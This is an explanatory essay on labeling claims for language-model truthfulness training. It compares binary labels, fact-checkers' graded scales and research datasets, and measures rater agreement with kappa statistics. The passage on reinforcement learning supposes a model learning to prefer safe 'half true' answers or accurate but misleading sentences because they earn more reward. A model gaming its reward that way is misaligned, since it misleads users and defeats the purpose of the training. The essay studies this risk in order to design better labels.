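# Should truthfulness training use graded and contested verdicts instead of true/false labels?

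## What a verdict on a claim can record

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on judgments of its answers, usually in part to make it truthful, so that it says what is true. For that they need labels, which are verdicts that a person, or sometimes another model, gives on claims (statements that can be checked against evidence). Most labels in training data are binary, meaning that they have two values, such as true and false for a statement or right and wrong for an answer to a question. Professional fact-checkers, who judge politicians' statements and social media rumours, often prefer graded verdicts, which sit on an ordered scale with steps such as "half true" between the two ends. The best-known of these scales is probably the six-step Truth-O-Meter of the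 American site PolitiFact.

Many statements seem neither simply right nor simply wrong, and a graded scale allows a middle verdict for them. This helps only if a middle verdict always means the same thing, and in practice it can mean at least five different things.

### How labels enter training

The simplest training method is imitation, in which developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model until it becomes more likely to produce answers like them. They use verdicts to filter the collection, keeping answers labeled "true" and leaving out the rest. A half-true answer must also be either included or left out, unless the developers give it a smaller weight.

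Developers also train on comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. They usually then train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. Each comparison records only which answer is better, not by how much. With binary labels, two false answers tie even if one is slightly wrong and the other is entirely made up. A graded scale breaks some of these ties.

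In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. A binary label converts easily into 1 or 0. With graded verdicts, the developer has to decide what reward each grade gets, and that choice can change which answers the model learns to give. Suppose a true answer gets 1, a half-true answer 0.5 and a false answer 0. On a hard question where the model has a 40% chance of getting a straight answer right, trying earns 0.4 on average. A safe answer that raters reliably call half true earns 0.5, so training will push the model toward the safe answer. The developer may accept this if "half true" means a roughly correct figure, but if it means an accurate sentence that misleads the reader, training will reward misleading sentences.

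All of these labels compare words with evidence, so they bear on truthfulness and only indirectly on honesty, which means saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs. A tour guide who repeats a wrong date in good faith is being honest, even though the date is false. A car dealer deceives a buyer by saying truthfully that a car has never failed an inspection, knowing that it has never had one. Labels also record only the raters' verdicts, so where raters share a mistake, training on their labels rewards a model for repeating it, even if the model has learned the right answer from the text it was trained on.

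Raters may also fail to distinguish the two. *One “True” Meaning* (Mankowitz, 2024) discusses an experiment by Reuter and Brun in which participants read about Robert, who tells a companion that Jill is at a party. Jill had told him she would go, but she has changed her plans and is not there. Asked whether Robert's answer was true or false, 59.6% of participants chose "true". The figure did not differ significantly from an even split, and Mankowitz warns that a confusing question could explain it. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that at least plain factual cases are easy to label.

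### Three claims under a true/false label

In March 2022 many Americans on social media complained that members of Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise. Curet (2022), in *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise*, checked this for PolitiFact and rated it False. Members have earned $174,000 a year since 2009, and the spending bill behind the complaint kept their pay frozen. The bill's 21% increase was in the allowance that House members use for staff, travel and office rent, and it was the largest since Congress authorized the allowance in 1996. FactCheck.org, in *Spending Bill Includes Pay Raise for Staffers, Not Members of Congress*, added that the money would probably mean higher pay for the staff. On essentially the same facts, Snopes rated the claim "Mostly False" in *Did Congress ‘Give Itself a 21% Raise’ in 2022?*, and the News Literacy Project labeled it "misleading"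 in *No, Congress didn’t vote to give itself a 21% pay raise*.

The binary label "false" is correct here, but it omits the grain of fact behind the claim. It doesn't distinguish the pay-raise claim from a complete fabrication, or favour an answer that explains the office budgets over a flat denial.

The next claim has the opposite problem. In August 2023 Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia and a candidate for the Senate, posted that credit card debt was above $1 trillion for the first time ever. The figure was right, according to New York Federal Reserve data, but Justice offered it as proof that "Bidenomics", President Biden's economic policy, was hammering Americans. Moseberry (2023), in *Does national credit card debt exceed $1 trillion for the first time*, rated the statement Mostly True and supplied the missing context. Household debt had fallen from around 100% of gross domestic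 product in 2007 to 2009 to 73% in early 2023, and credit cards made up only about 6% of consumer debt, though that share had risen from 5.2% two years earlier. Moseberry also noted that no president controls the economy to that extent.

The binary label for Justice's sentence is "true". A rater who marked it "false" to penalize its political message would teach the model a wrong fact about debt. But the label "true" does not assess the message, and a model trained only on such labels could write a heavily slanted answer in which every sentence would be labeled "true".

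Economists who know the evidence are divided on the claim "Raising the minimum wage noticeably reduces low-skilled employment", but a binary scheme still requires labeling it true or false. The label then depends on which rater got the item, or on a vote, and a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Training on that label rewards the model for flatly asserting one side. The claim also sets no threshold for "noticeably" and gives no size for the raise, so two economists could agree on every number and still give opposite verdicts.

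### Five meanings of "half true"

Giving all three claims a middle label would make them look alike in the data, even though each has a different problem.

Sometimes a middle verdict means that *some parts of a compound claim are right*. Suppose someone posted that the House raised both its office budgets and its members' salaries by 21%, and only the part about budgets is true. Crimmins (2005), in *Is it possible for a statement to be partially true*, gives the example "2 > 1 and 7 > 9" and reports that logicians usually call such a sentence simply false, because "and" requires both halves to hold. A rater who writes "half true" is instead counting the true parts. That count is useful, but it depends on how the rater divides the claim. If the post included two more correct details about the spending bill, it would be three-quarters true, even though the statement about salaries would still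 be false.

A middle verdict can also mean that *a figure is close but wrong*. The House allowance rose 21%, from $640 million to $774.4 million. A claim that it rose 20% would be off by one percentage point, and a claim that it rose 40% would be off by nineteen. Both claims are wrong, but few people would want to treat them the same.

In *Two Kinds of Partial Truth*, the philosopher Paul Égré offers a comparison that helps distinguish compound claims from near misses. A surface can be partly blue because one patch of it is fully blue, or blue to some extent because all of it is blue-green. A compound claim is like the first surface, and a near miss is like the second. Only the near miss requires truth itself to have degrees, since the parts of a compound claim can each be wholly true or wholly false. One could object that even a near miss is better described by its error in percentage points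 than by a degree of truth. That seems a fair point, but the tally of true parts and the size of the error do at least both measure how well the statement matches the world.

The remaining meanings do not. When *the words are accurate but the impression is false*, as with the credit card post, the statement is already fully true. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are true. One of its examples is a post that accurately reports changes in a poverty measure under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other, and gives too little attention to the pandemic and to temporary relief programmes. A rater who marks such a post down to "half true" is grading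 its likely effect on an audience. Truth and misleadingness can vary independently, so a single scale loses some information about one of them.

A middle verdict can also mean that *the rater is unsure*. A rater who has no time to check a 2,700-page spending bill may put the pay-raise claim in the middle even though the claim is false. More evidence would move the verdict to one end. A probability is the natural way to record this doubt. Unlike a vague "half true", it makes it possible to check the rater's calibration, which means checking whether claims rated at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time.

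Finally, *competent judges may disagree*. The middle value then describes the group as a whole and may not match any member's view. If five economists are confident that the minimum-wage claim is true and five are confident that it is false, the average verdict is 0.5. Ten raters would also average 0.5 if they all judged the claim "half true", or if they all had no idea and chose the midpoint. In practice, a contested claim differs from one that a rater has not looked into because more evidence of the kind the economists already have may not lead them to agree.

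In 2023, on his blog The Underground Thomist, the philosopher J. Budziszewski made a similar complaint about logic with intermediate truth values. He listed several things that people call half true, including being more or less sure of something, and objected that a system of inference with one name for all of them treats them all the same, when each needs to be handled differently. The complaint applies at least as well to a column of training labels.

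### Do degrees of truth exist at all?

Budziszewski concludes that nothing lies between true and false. Other philosophers disagree, and the most developed account of half-truths among them is Égré's *Half-Truths and the Liar* (2021), which starts from ordinary grammar. People say "very true", "partly true" and "not completely true", but "partly prime" and "not completely pregnant" sound wrong. "True" also differs from "tall", which has no upper limit, so nobody is completely tall. Égré groups "true" with words like "full", which name the end of a scale but also have a looser use. A half-full glass is full to some extent, though not full in the strict sense.

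In Égré's formal version, each sentence receives a value between 0 and 1. A sentence is strictly true if its value is 1 and "tolerantly" true if its value is above 0. Half-truths are only tolerantly true. The values reflect the different ways of reading a sentence. One of his examples, taken from a customer review, is a seller's description of a closet organizer as 27 inches high. The description is true if one leaves out the attachments that the buyer must fix to the top, and false if one includes them. In the Bible, Abraham tells King Abimelech that Sarah is his sister, when she is both his half-sister and his wife. Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with Monica Lewinsky was true on the narrow definition put to him in legal questioning and false on the everyday one. On this account, one sentence is "more true" than another if it holds on every reading on which the other holds and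 on at least one more.

Égré himself does not think that "half" in "half true" is an exact measure, because the list of possible readings may have no end and a single important reading can outweigh several others. This is a reason to distrust the 0.5 that a training script might substitute for "half true". He also grants that, on a given reading, a claim is either true or not. Fine gradations may also add little to reasoning. Cobreros, Égré, Ripley and colleagues argue in *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth* that three truth values can serve the central logical purposes of a whole continuum.

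Mankowitz's *Not Half True* (2023) argues that "true" is not genuinely gradable and that phrases such as "very true" have other explanations. In a later article, she lists Égré among those who think that "true" changes its meaning with context, and she tests that idea using methods linguists apply to ambiguous words. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" can make sense if the speaker is looking at a river, whereas "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" sounds like a contradiction. "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too" jars because "banks" needs two meanings at once, but "That Chaplin is funny and that Chaplin died in 1977 are true" does not jar in this way. She finds no good evidence that "true" has several meanings, though she allows that the jarring test can miss meanings that are very similar.

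These tests use matters of taste and logical paradoxes, so they do not directly apply to Abraham or the closet organizer. But those examples hardly need a graded notion of truth. In Abraham's sentence, "sister" has two readings, and once a rater has settled which one is at issue, Égré too expects a plain yes or no. The dispute is therefore narrower for someone designing labels than it looks. On either view, a rater can split a compound claim, fix the reading and note the size of a numerical error, and many claims will then no longer need a rating in the middle of the scale. These steps do not settle the credit card claim or the minimum-wage claim. Justice's figure is correct on any reasonable reading, and the economists could agree on exactly what "noticeably" means and still disagree about employment.

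## Choosing a rating scale

Fact-checkers were rating such claims years before chatbots were trained on their verdicts, and many datasets of labeled claims use their scales. PolitiFact introduced the Truth-O-Meter in 2007. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founding editor, described the six levels in *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013).

| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
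| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partially accurate, but missing important details or out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

Only some of these steps concern accuracy. Mostly True statements are accurate, like True ones, but the reader needs to know more, and Pants on Fire statements are inaccurate, like False ones, but more absurd. The definition of Half True has also changed. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007) applied it to statements that were "accurate" but left out important details. By 2013 the wording was "partially accurate", which also covers statements that get something wrong. A dataset that combines both periods may therefore use the same label for two kinds of statement.

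### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

At PolitiFact, the reporter who researched the claim writes the article and recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors then decides. Lucas Graves, a researcher, sat in on 25 of these meetings. According to his account in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, two of three editors had to agree, though they preferred unanimity and usually reached it. Meetings often took 10 to 15 minutes and occasionally hours. In one case PolitiFact had to replace an editor who could not decide.

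A reporter for the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) described one such meeting in *How 'half true' happens* (CJR, 2012). Nikki Haley, then governor of South Carolina, had said that President Obama and his National Labor Relations Board sued Boeing over a plant in her state. Adair took two colleagues through a checklist. They found that the statement was not literally true, because the board had filed a complaint, which leads to a hearing and not to a lawsuit, but that "sued" could be read as loose shorthand. They had contacted Haley, whose spokesman argued that Obama was answerable for a board whose members he appointed. They had apparently rated similar claims Half True, and they settled on that rating again. One editor's reason was that Obama had no hand in the complaint. The rating therefore covered two problems, the loose use of "sued" and the stretched attribution to Obama, and someone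 who sees only the label can't identify either.

Looking back at earlier rulings takes little effort and helps keep the meaning of a middle grade consistent, and a labeling team could easily do the same. It does not always work. When a reader complained about a split ruling on a job-creation claim, Adair conceded in a reply published by PolitiFact that the site had not always been consistent on such claims.

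Two of PolitiFact's other rules affect anyone who reuses its ratings. It places the burden of proof on the speaker, so an unsupported claim can get a low rating even if nobody has evidence against it. It also judges each statement on the information available when it was made. Jim Justice's "for the first time ever" was right in August 2023 and would be wrong today, so a dataset that reuses PolitiFact's labels should record when each statement was made.

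The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which also began in 2007, rated statements on a scale of one to four Pinocchios. One Pinocchio meant shaded or selective facts without outright falsehood, roughly "mostly true". Two meant significant omissions or exaggerations, with or without a factual error. Three meant a significant factual error or an obvious contradiction, and four meant a "whopper". A wholly true statement could earn a Geppetto checkmark. Glenn Kessler, who wrote the column from 2011, promised on his website to withhold judgment until he had more facts if an issue was very complex or had good arguments on both sides.

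The number of Pinocchios could depend on the speaker's conduct as well as on the claim. Kessler sometimes gave more to politicians who kept repeating a debunked figure. In *Glenn Kessler Believes Fact-Checkers Are Getting Easier to Ignore* (CJR, 2025), he said he gave none to a politician who admitted the error. Joe Biden avoided four Pinocchios in the 2020 campaign by conceding on the radio that he had been wrong to say he opposed the Iraq War from the start. Ratings like these make poor training labels because the same sentence can get four Pinocchios or none, though they may be a sensible way to treat politicians. The Post abandoned the column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026).

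Snopes, which began by checking urban legends, uses some categories that do not fit on a line from true to false. AllSides, a site that rates media bias, mentions "miscaptioned" and "outdated" among them. Such labels are more informative than a middle grade because they identify what is wrong with the claim. Other Snopes ratings are broader, such as *Mixture*, for claims with significant elements of both truth and falsity, and *Unproven*, for claims on which the evidence is "inconclusive or self-contradictory". *Unproven* therefore combines two of the meanings that a middle verdict can have. Snopes gave this rating to a doubtful Mark Twain quotation, and the minimum-wage claim could get it too.

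Instead of giving a rating, FactCheck.org's writers explain in prose what is wrong with a claim. According to *Our Process* (2025), the site's account of its methods, they drop a claim if the speaker's evidence shows that it is accurate. The site's archive therefore contains few true statements, and a model trained on it alone would learn mostly from flawed claims. By contrast, Duke Reporters' Lab reports that local American outlets have been signing up to write "fact briefs", which answer a factual question with yes or no.

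### The argument over ratings

Brooks Jackson, who founded FactCheck.org, objected to rating scales in *Firefighters, Fact-Checking and American Journalism*, his farewell essay as director in 2012. He accepted that some statements are clearly true and others provably false, but argued that nobody has an agreed way to measure the degrees of falsehood in between. His example was a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the poll behind the claim, 40% of Americans called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson would have called it false, while noting that "conservative" was the most common of the three answers.

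The example supports his complaint, since one organisation gave the same sentence two different grades. Instead of grades, he proposes a binary label with a corrected sentence attached. Developers who train by imitation could use the corrected sentence directly as an example of a good answer. But the senator's nearly accurate statement would still get the same label as an outright invention.

Adair replied ten years later in *PolitiFact at 15* (Adair, 2022). He agreed that reducing a complex article to "Half True" is subjective, but called it a tremendous service to readers who may not want to read 1,000 words. He also thought the ratings less subjective than critics suppose, because they are based on thorough research and a detailed method. Saving readers time has little bearing on training data, since a developer can keep the whole article. The research and method matter more, provided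 that the developer does keep the article and can check what the rating was for. Poynter (2013), published by the institute that now owns PolitiFact, also defended ratings on the grounds that they can take account of a false conclusion that a politician draws from three true statements.

Adair also recalled that Mostly False was originally called "Barely True", which many readers did not understand. When the National Republican Congressional Committee received that rating, it announced "POLITIFACT OHIO SAYS TRUE". PolitiFact renamed the level and rated the announcement Pants on Fire. The definition stayed almost the same, but raters who see only the names could easily use "barely true" and "mostly false" differently.

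A scale from true to false has no rating for a claim that is merely unsubstantiated, and better names for the ratings would not fix that. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan raised this problem in *Another factchecking fiasco* (CJR, 2012), after Senator Harry Reid said an unnamed investor had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire in *Harry Reid says anonymous source told him Mitt Romney didn't pay taxes* (Jacobson, 2012), and the Washington Post gave it four Pinocchios. Nyhan agreed that Reid deserved criticism, and noted that experts had called the claim "preposterous" and "extremely unlikely". But Romney had not released the tax returns that could settle the matter, and PolitiFact could not prove the claim false. Time added that an average reader would take the rating to mean that Romney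 had paid taxes.

A language model could learn the same mistake. If "Pants on Fire" is coded as 0, training rewards the model for denying the claim, and so for asserting that Romney paid taxes in years for which the public had not seen his tax returns.

Nyhan preferred to drop the labels and discuss whether the evidence supports a claim. A smaller change is to add a category. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* scale has "Unfounded" for statements with insufficient evidence and "Misleading" for those that badly distort an element of truth. "Unfounded" has no natural position between true and false, so a developer would have to store it separately from the numeric ratings.

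### From ratings to training labels

Early research datasets used the fact-checkers' ratings directly. LIAR, which William Yang Wang released in 2017, consists of 12,836 statements, each with one of PolitiFact's six ratings, including "barely true", the old name for "mostly false". It gives the speaker, the speaker's job and the setting, but not the evidence behind the rating. A model trained on it can therefore learn which politicians tend to get bad ratings without learning how to check a claim.

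FEVER, from 2018, labels claims by their relation to a body of text instead of by degree of truth. Its annotators judged each claim against Wikipedia as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The third label fits an unsubstantiated claim like Reid's. However, it describes what is in Wikipedia, which may differ from what anyone could find out. An accurate but slanted statement like Justice's would count as supported.

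AVeriTeC (2023) returned to claims that fact-checkers had investigated and paired them with evidence from the web. It added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", for claims on which the evidence conflicts and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. The minimum-wage claim is of the first kind and the credit card claim is of the second, so both would get the same label.

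More recent datasets tend to give each claim several labels instead of adding grades to a single scale. Yi lists several examples. M4FC (2025), which covers claims with images, keeps a true/false verdict but has separate labels for whether the image is fake and whether it shows the stated place. MM-Misleading (2026) labels news items only for misleading omission. VeriTaS (2026) divides the verdict into several standardised dimensions, and Yi's own RCMN dataset separates misleadingness from truth. This seems the better direction, because a single middle grade has to cover many different faults.

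Pooling verdicts from many fact-checkers gives developers more data, but fact-checkers use different rating scales. Yi examined Fact-Check Insights, a collection of 260,863 fact-checks, and found 24,869 distinct rating labels from 1,007 organisations. Only 7% of the entries are in English, and many of the labels are presumably translations or spelling variants of one another. Developers would have to confirm this before merging labels, and the differences between "Mixture", "Half True" and two Pinocchios would remain. Yi used the collection to find claims and evidence, but did not adopt its ratings as labels.

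Even one scale is awkward to convert. If a developer spaces the Truth-O-Meter's six levels evenly from 0 to 1, Half True gets 0.6, because three levels lie below it and two above. Merging Pants on Fire with False first, since both mean "not accurate", gives Half True 0.5. Splitting the six levels evenly into true and false puts Half True on the true side. The senator's claim about a conservative majority would then count as true, although 40% is not a majority.

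### How many levels raters can use

A longer scale helps only if raters can tell its levels apart. *How Many Truth Levels?* (Roitero, Demartini and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 60 statements from LIAR, ten from each of its six truth levels. Ten paid online workers rated each statement from 0 to 100. In a parallel run, workers used magnitude estimation, in which they could give any positive number and a statement that seemed twice as true got twice the number.

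On the 0–100 scale, the median score rose with each level of PolitiFact's scale, so the workers as a group ordered the levels as the editors did. But individual workers clearly preferred multiples of ten, which suggests that many were in effect using a scale of about eleven levels. The average scores from the two runs correlated at only 0.42, which suggests that the format or random noise affected the scores considerably. With only ten statements per level, Roitero and colleagues could not say which scale was better.

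*The Magnitude of Truth* (Soprano, Tapu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 120 PolitiFact claims, 20 from each of the six levels. Two hundred American workers searched for evidence and then rated each claim they were given with any positive number. Ten workers judged each claim. The team rescaled each worker's numbers to run from 0 to 5 and compared these 1,200 ratings with another 1,200 from an earlier study, which had used the same claims and design but PolitiFact's six levels. They also merged neighbouring levels into three groups and into two. No worker used a two-level or three-level scale, so those results show only the effect of merging levels after the ratings were collected.

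The table gives the share of ratings that matched PolitiFact's. The guessing rates follow from the equal number of claims at each level.

| Levels after merging | Guessing | One rater, six levels | One rater, any number | Ten raters combined, six levels | Ten raters combined, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 63% | 83% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 51% | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 29% | 24% | 37% | 32% |

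Combining ratings from ten people made far more difference than changing the scale. Single raters did somewhat better with six levels than with free numbers, but once the ratings were combined, the differences in accuracy were no longer statistically significant. Increasing the number of raters from seven to ten did not significantly improve the combined ratings' agreement with PolitiFact's. With free numbers, two-level accuracy also depended on how the ratings were combined. It was 80% when the team gave more weight to raters who agreed with others, 75% with a plain average and 57% with a geometric mean, which handles zeros poorly.

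The workers barely distinguished between some of PolitiFact's levels. In the free-number run, the average scores for Pants on Fire, False and Mostly False did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did those for Half True, Mostly True and True. In the six-level run, Half True differed significantly from the two levels above it but not from Mostly False, so its grouping depended on the scale. Soprano and colleagues propose three groups, with Half True on its own in the middle.

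For a project with non-expert raters, these results favour using about three levels and several raters per claim over a fine scale and one rater. The results measure only how well the crowd reproduced PolitiFact's ratings, so a worker who had good reason to disagree with the editors counted as wrong. Experts with more time may be able to use more levels, although Kessler told CJR that the Post's team could spend hours debating whether a claim deserved three Pinocchios or four.

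### The three claims on each scale

In the table below, "published" marks verdicts the fact-checkers gave. The other entries are the verdicts that best fit the claim under each scale's definitions.

| Scale | Congress gave itself a 21% pay raise | Credit card debt is above $1 trillion for the first time | Raising the minimum wage noticeably reduces low-skilled employment | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
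| True/false | False | True | Either, depending on the rater | The grain of fact in the first claim, the slant of the second and the dispute over the third |
| Truth-O-Meter and LIAR | False (published) | Mostly True (published) | No good fit; Half True is nearest | Whether missing context, an error or a dispute lowered the rating |
| Pinocchios | Three | One or two | Judgment withheld | How far the speaker's conduct affected the count |
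| Snopes | Mostly False (published) | Mostly True | Unproven | Whether the evidence is thin or conflicting |
| FactCheck.org | Article correcting the claim (published) | Article adding context | Article describing the dispute | A value that a training program can use directly |
| FEVER | Refuted | Supported | No good fit | The slant of the second claim, and the difference between conflicting and missing evidence |
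| AVeriTeC | Refuted | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | The difference between a slanted claim and a disputed one |
| Average on a 0–100 scale | Low | High, or lower if raters penalize the slant | Near 50 if raters split evenly | The reason for the number, and the spread of opinion behind it |

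## Measuring whether raters agree

Soprano and colleagues found that non-expert raters often confuse neighbouring levels of the Truth-O-Meter. Professional fact-checkers have more training and more time per claim, so one would expect them to agree more often. How much they agree depends a lot on how agreement is measured.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of claims on which two raters give the same verdict. The trouble is that raters also agree by luck. If two raters each call 90% of claims false and pick those claims at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

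kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The chance agreement for each level is the share of items the first rater put at that level times the share the second rater put there, and adding these products gives the total chance agreement.

Suppose that Ana and Ben grade the same 100 claims on five levels. The rows show Ana's verdicts and the columns show Ben's.

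| Ana \ Ben | False | Mostly False | Half True | Mostly True | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Mostly False | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Half True | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Mostly True | 0 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 56 of the 100 claims, those along the diagonal. Each rater uses each of the five levels 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, and kappa is (0.56 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.45.

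That looks mediocre, although Ana and Ben are never more than one level apart. Plain kappa treats "False" against "Mostly False" as just as bad as "False" against "True". Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance expected by chance)

Ana and Ben are one level apart on 44 claims, so their average distance is 0.44 levels. Raters who used the five levels equally often but at random would be 1.6 levels apart on average. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.44 / 1.6, or about 0.73. Some researchers square the distances first, which gives more weight to large gaps and here raises kappa to 0.89. The unweighted kappa for the same table is 0.45, so readers need to know which version a paper uses to interpret its result.

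If we merge the five levels into two, grouping False with Mostly False and the other three together, Ana and Ben agree on 86 claims. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and plain kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.71, although neither rater has changed a verdict. Merging hides 30 of their 44 disagreements and turns the other 14, all between Mostly False and Half True, into opposite verdicts.

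This matters to a developer who turns verdicts into rewards. If the five levels earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, replacing Ana's verdicts with Ben's changes the reward by 0.25 on 44 of the 100 claims, an average of 0.11 per claim. With two levels worth 0 and 1, it changes the reward by a full point on 14 claims, an average of 0.14. In this example, the binary labels have the higher plain kappa but noisier rewards. The kappa of 0.73 uses linear weights, which suit evenly spaced rewards because they count each level of distance equally.

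A single agreement figure also doesn't show where the raters disagree. Ben agrees with Ana on 16 of the 20 claims she calls False, but on only 6 of the 20 she calls Half True.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Real fact-checkers show much the same pattern. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those, the outlets agreed fairly well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less about statements around Half True and Mostly False. According to The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024), Lim found identical ratings for 49 of 77 claims on a five-point scale and a kappa of 0.47. The Washington Stand belongs to the Family Research Council, a conservative group that has disputed fact-checks of its own posts, but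 the figures fit Lim's summary and are close to Ana and Ben's unweighted result.

An earlier draft of Lim's study made headlines by reporting that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017) checked the draft's tables and found no statement that one outlet had rated true and the other false. The draft had split each scale in half and counted ratings in different halves as opposites, even when they were neighbours. Four of the 14 cases, for instance, were between Mostly False and Two Pinocchios. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, added that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False, so some of the disagreement may have come from translating one scale into the other. The kappa of 0.52 in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) also comes from the draft.

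In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term as president that PolitiFact had rated Half True or lower. They found 77% of them in the Washington Post's database of his false and misleading claims. Where they could compare the two outlets' grades, they found a moderate correlation of 0.45. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to Half True statements looked close to random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

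Correlation and kappa measure different things. If the Post were always exactly one level harsher than PolitiFact, the correlation would be perfect, even though the two would never give the same grade. The statements from the Post all had two to four Pinocchios, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation.

The same restriction makes another of the study's results look stronger than it is. Markowitz and colleagues report nearly complete agreement on the "bottom line", meaning whether a statement was true or false. But every statement in the Post's data was already false or misleading, so most of the agreement came from how the statements were selected. The researchers also looked for exceptions and found that, of 64 statements PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, only one was in the Post's database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org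 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact. But only three of those 29 overlaps involved a statement PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True. There is good evidence that fact-checkers rarely rate a statement true when another has rated it false, but weaker evidence that they agree on which statements are true.

Raters can also disagree when labels are binary. The Washington Stand describes a 2023 study by Aslett and colleagues in which four to six professional fact-checkers rated each of 265 news articles as either true or false/misleading. They were unanimous on 45% of the articles, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues, three fact-checkers were unanimous on 49% of 207 articles, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38. Whole articles are harder to rate than single claims because a rater must decide how many errors make an article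 false. Developers have the same problem when they label a chatbot's long answers as right or wrong.

### A closer look at 749 matched claims

A larger study found much more agreement. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact from January 2016 to August 2022 and found only one real conflict in 749 matching claims.

Raw agreement was lower. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of the claims, or 69.6%. Merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False raised this only to 74.2%. The team arrived at the count of one conflict after reading the 228 claims with different ratings and sorting them by cause.

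| Cause of the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more specific ratings | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned", which PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | One site gave the congressional pay-raise claim some credit for the larger office budgets |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | "Five people died" and "Only one person died" in the Capitol riot |
| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX and a vaccine Unproven; PolitiFact rated it False three days later |
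| Real conflict | 1 | A statement by Ben Carson about voter fraud |

The sorting supports the view that the two sites seldom disagree about facts, but a model trains on their ratings. Without the 57 pairs that were different claims, 692 claims remain, and the two sites still rate 171 of them, about a quarter, differently. A developer who pooled the two archives would have inconsistent labels for those 171 claims.

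The "different focus" group is the most relevant to graded verdicts. Lee and colleagues give the pay-raise claim as an example, which one site rated False and the other Mostly False. The sites agreed on the facts and differed only on whether the larger office budgets earned the claim some credit. More research into the spending bill would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the grade should record.

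The team checked only the mismatches by hand, so it could have missed wrong pairs among the agreements. A program had paired the claims by comparing their wording. Lee and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023) reports that about 75% of the program's matches were correct when they tried it on Lim's hand-labeled statements. If that rate holds for the 749 claims, about 187 pairs were wrong, and the team found only 57 of them. The other 130 or so would be among the 521 agreements, because two unrelated claims that are both rated False look like agreement. Removing the 57 known errors raises the agreement rate to 75%, but also removing the suspected 130 brings it back to about 70%. Lee and colleagues also do not report kappa for the ratings, although both sites mostly check false claims and would often agree by chance.

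The one real conflict was over a claim about Carson's written statement that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True. PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it Mostly False. If they had first agreed on what "anyone" meant, they would probably have given similar ratings.

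### Shared bias and the choice of claims

Even perfect agreement would not prove that the verdicts are right. Two raters with the same blind spot have a kappa of 1.

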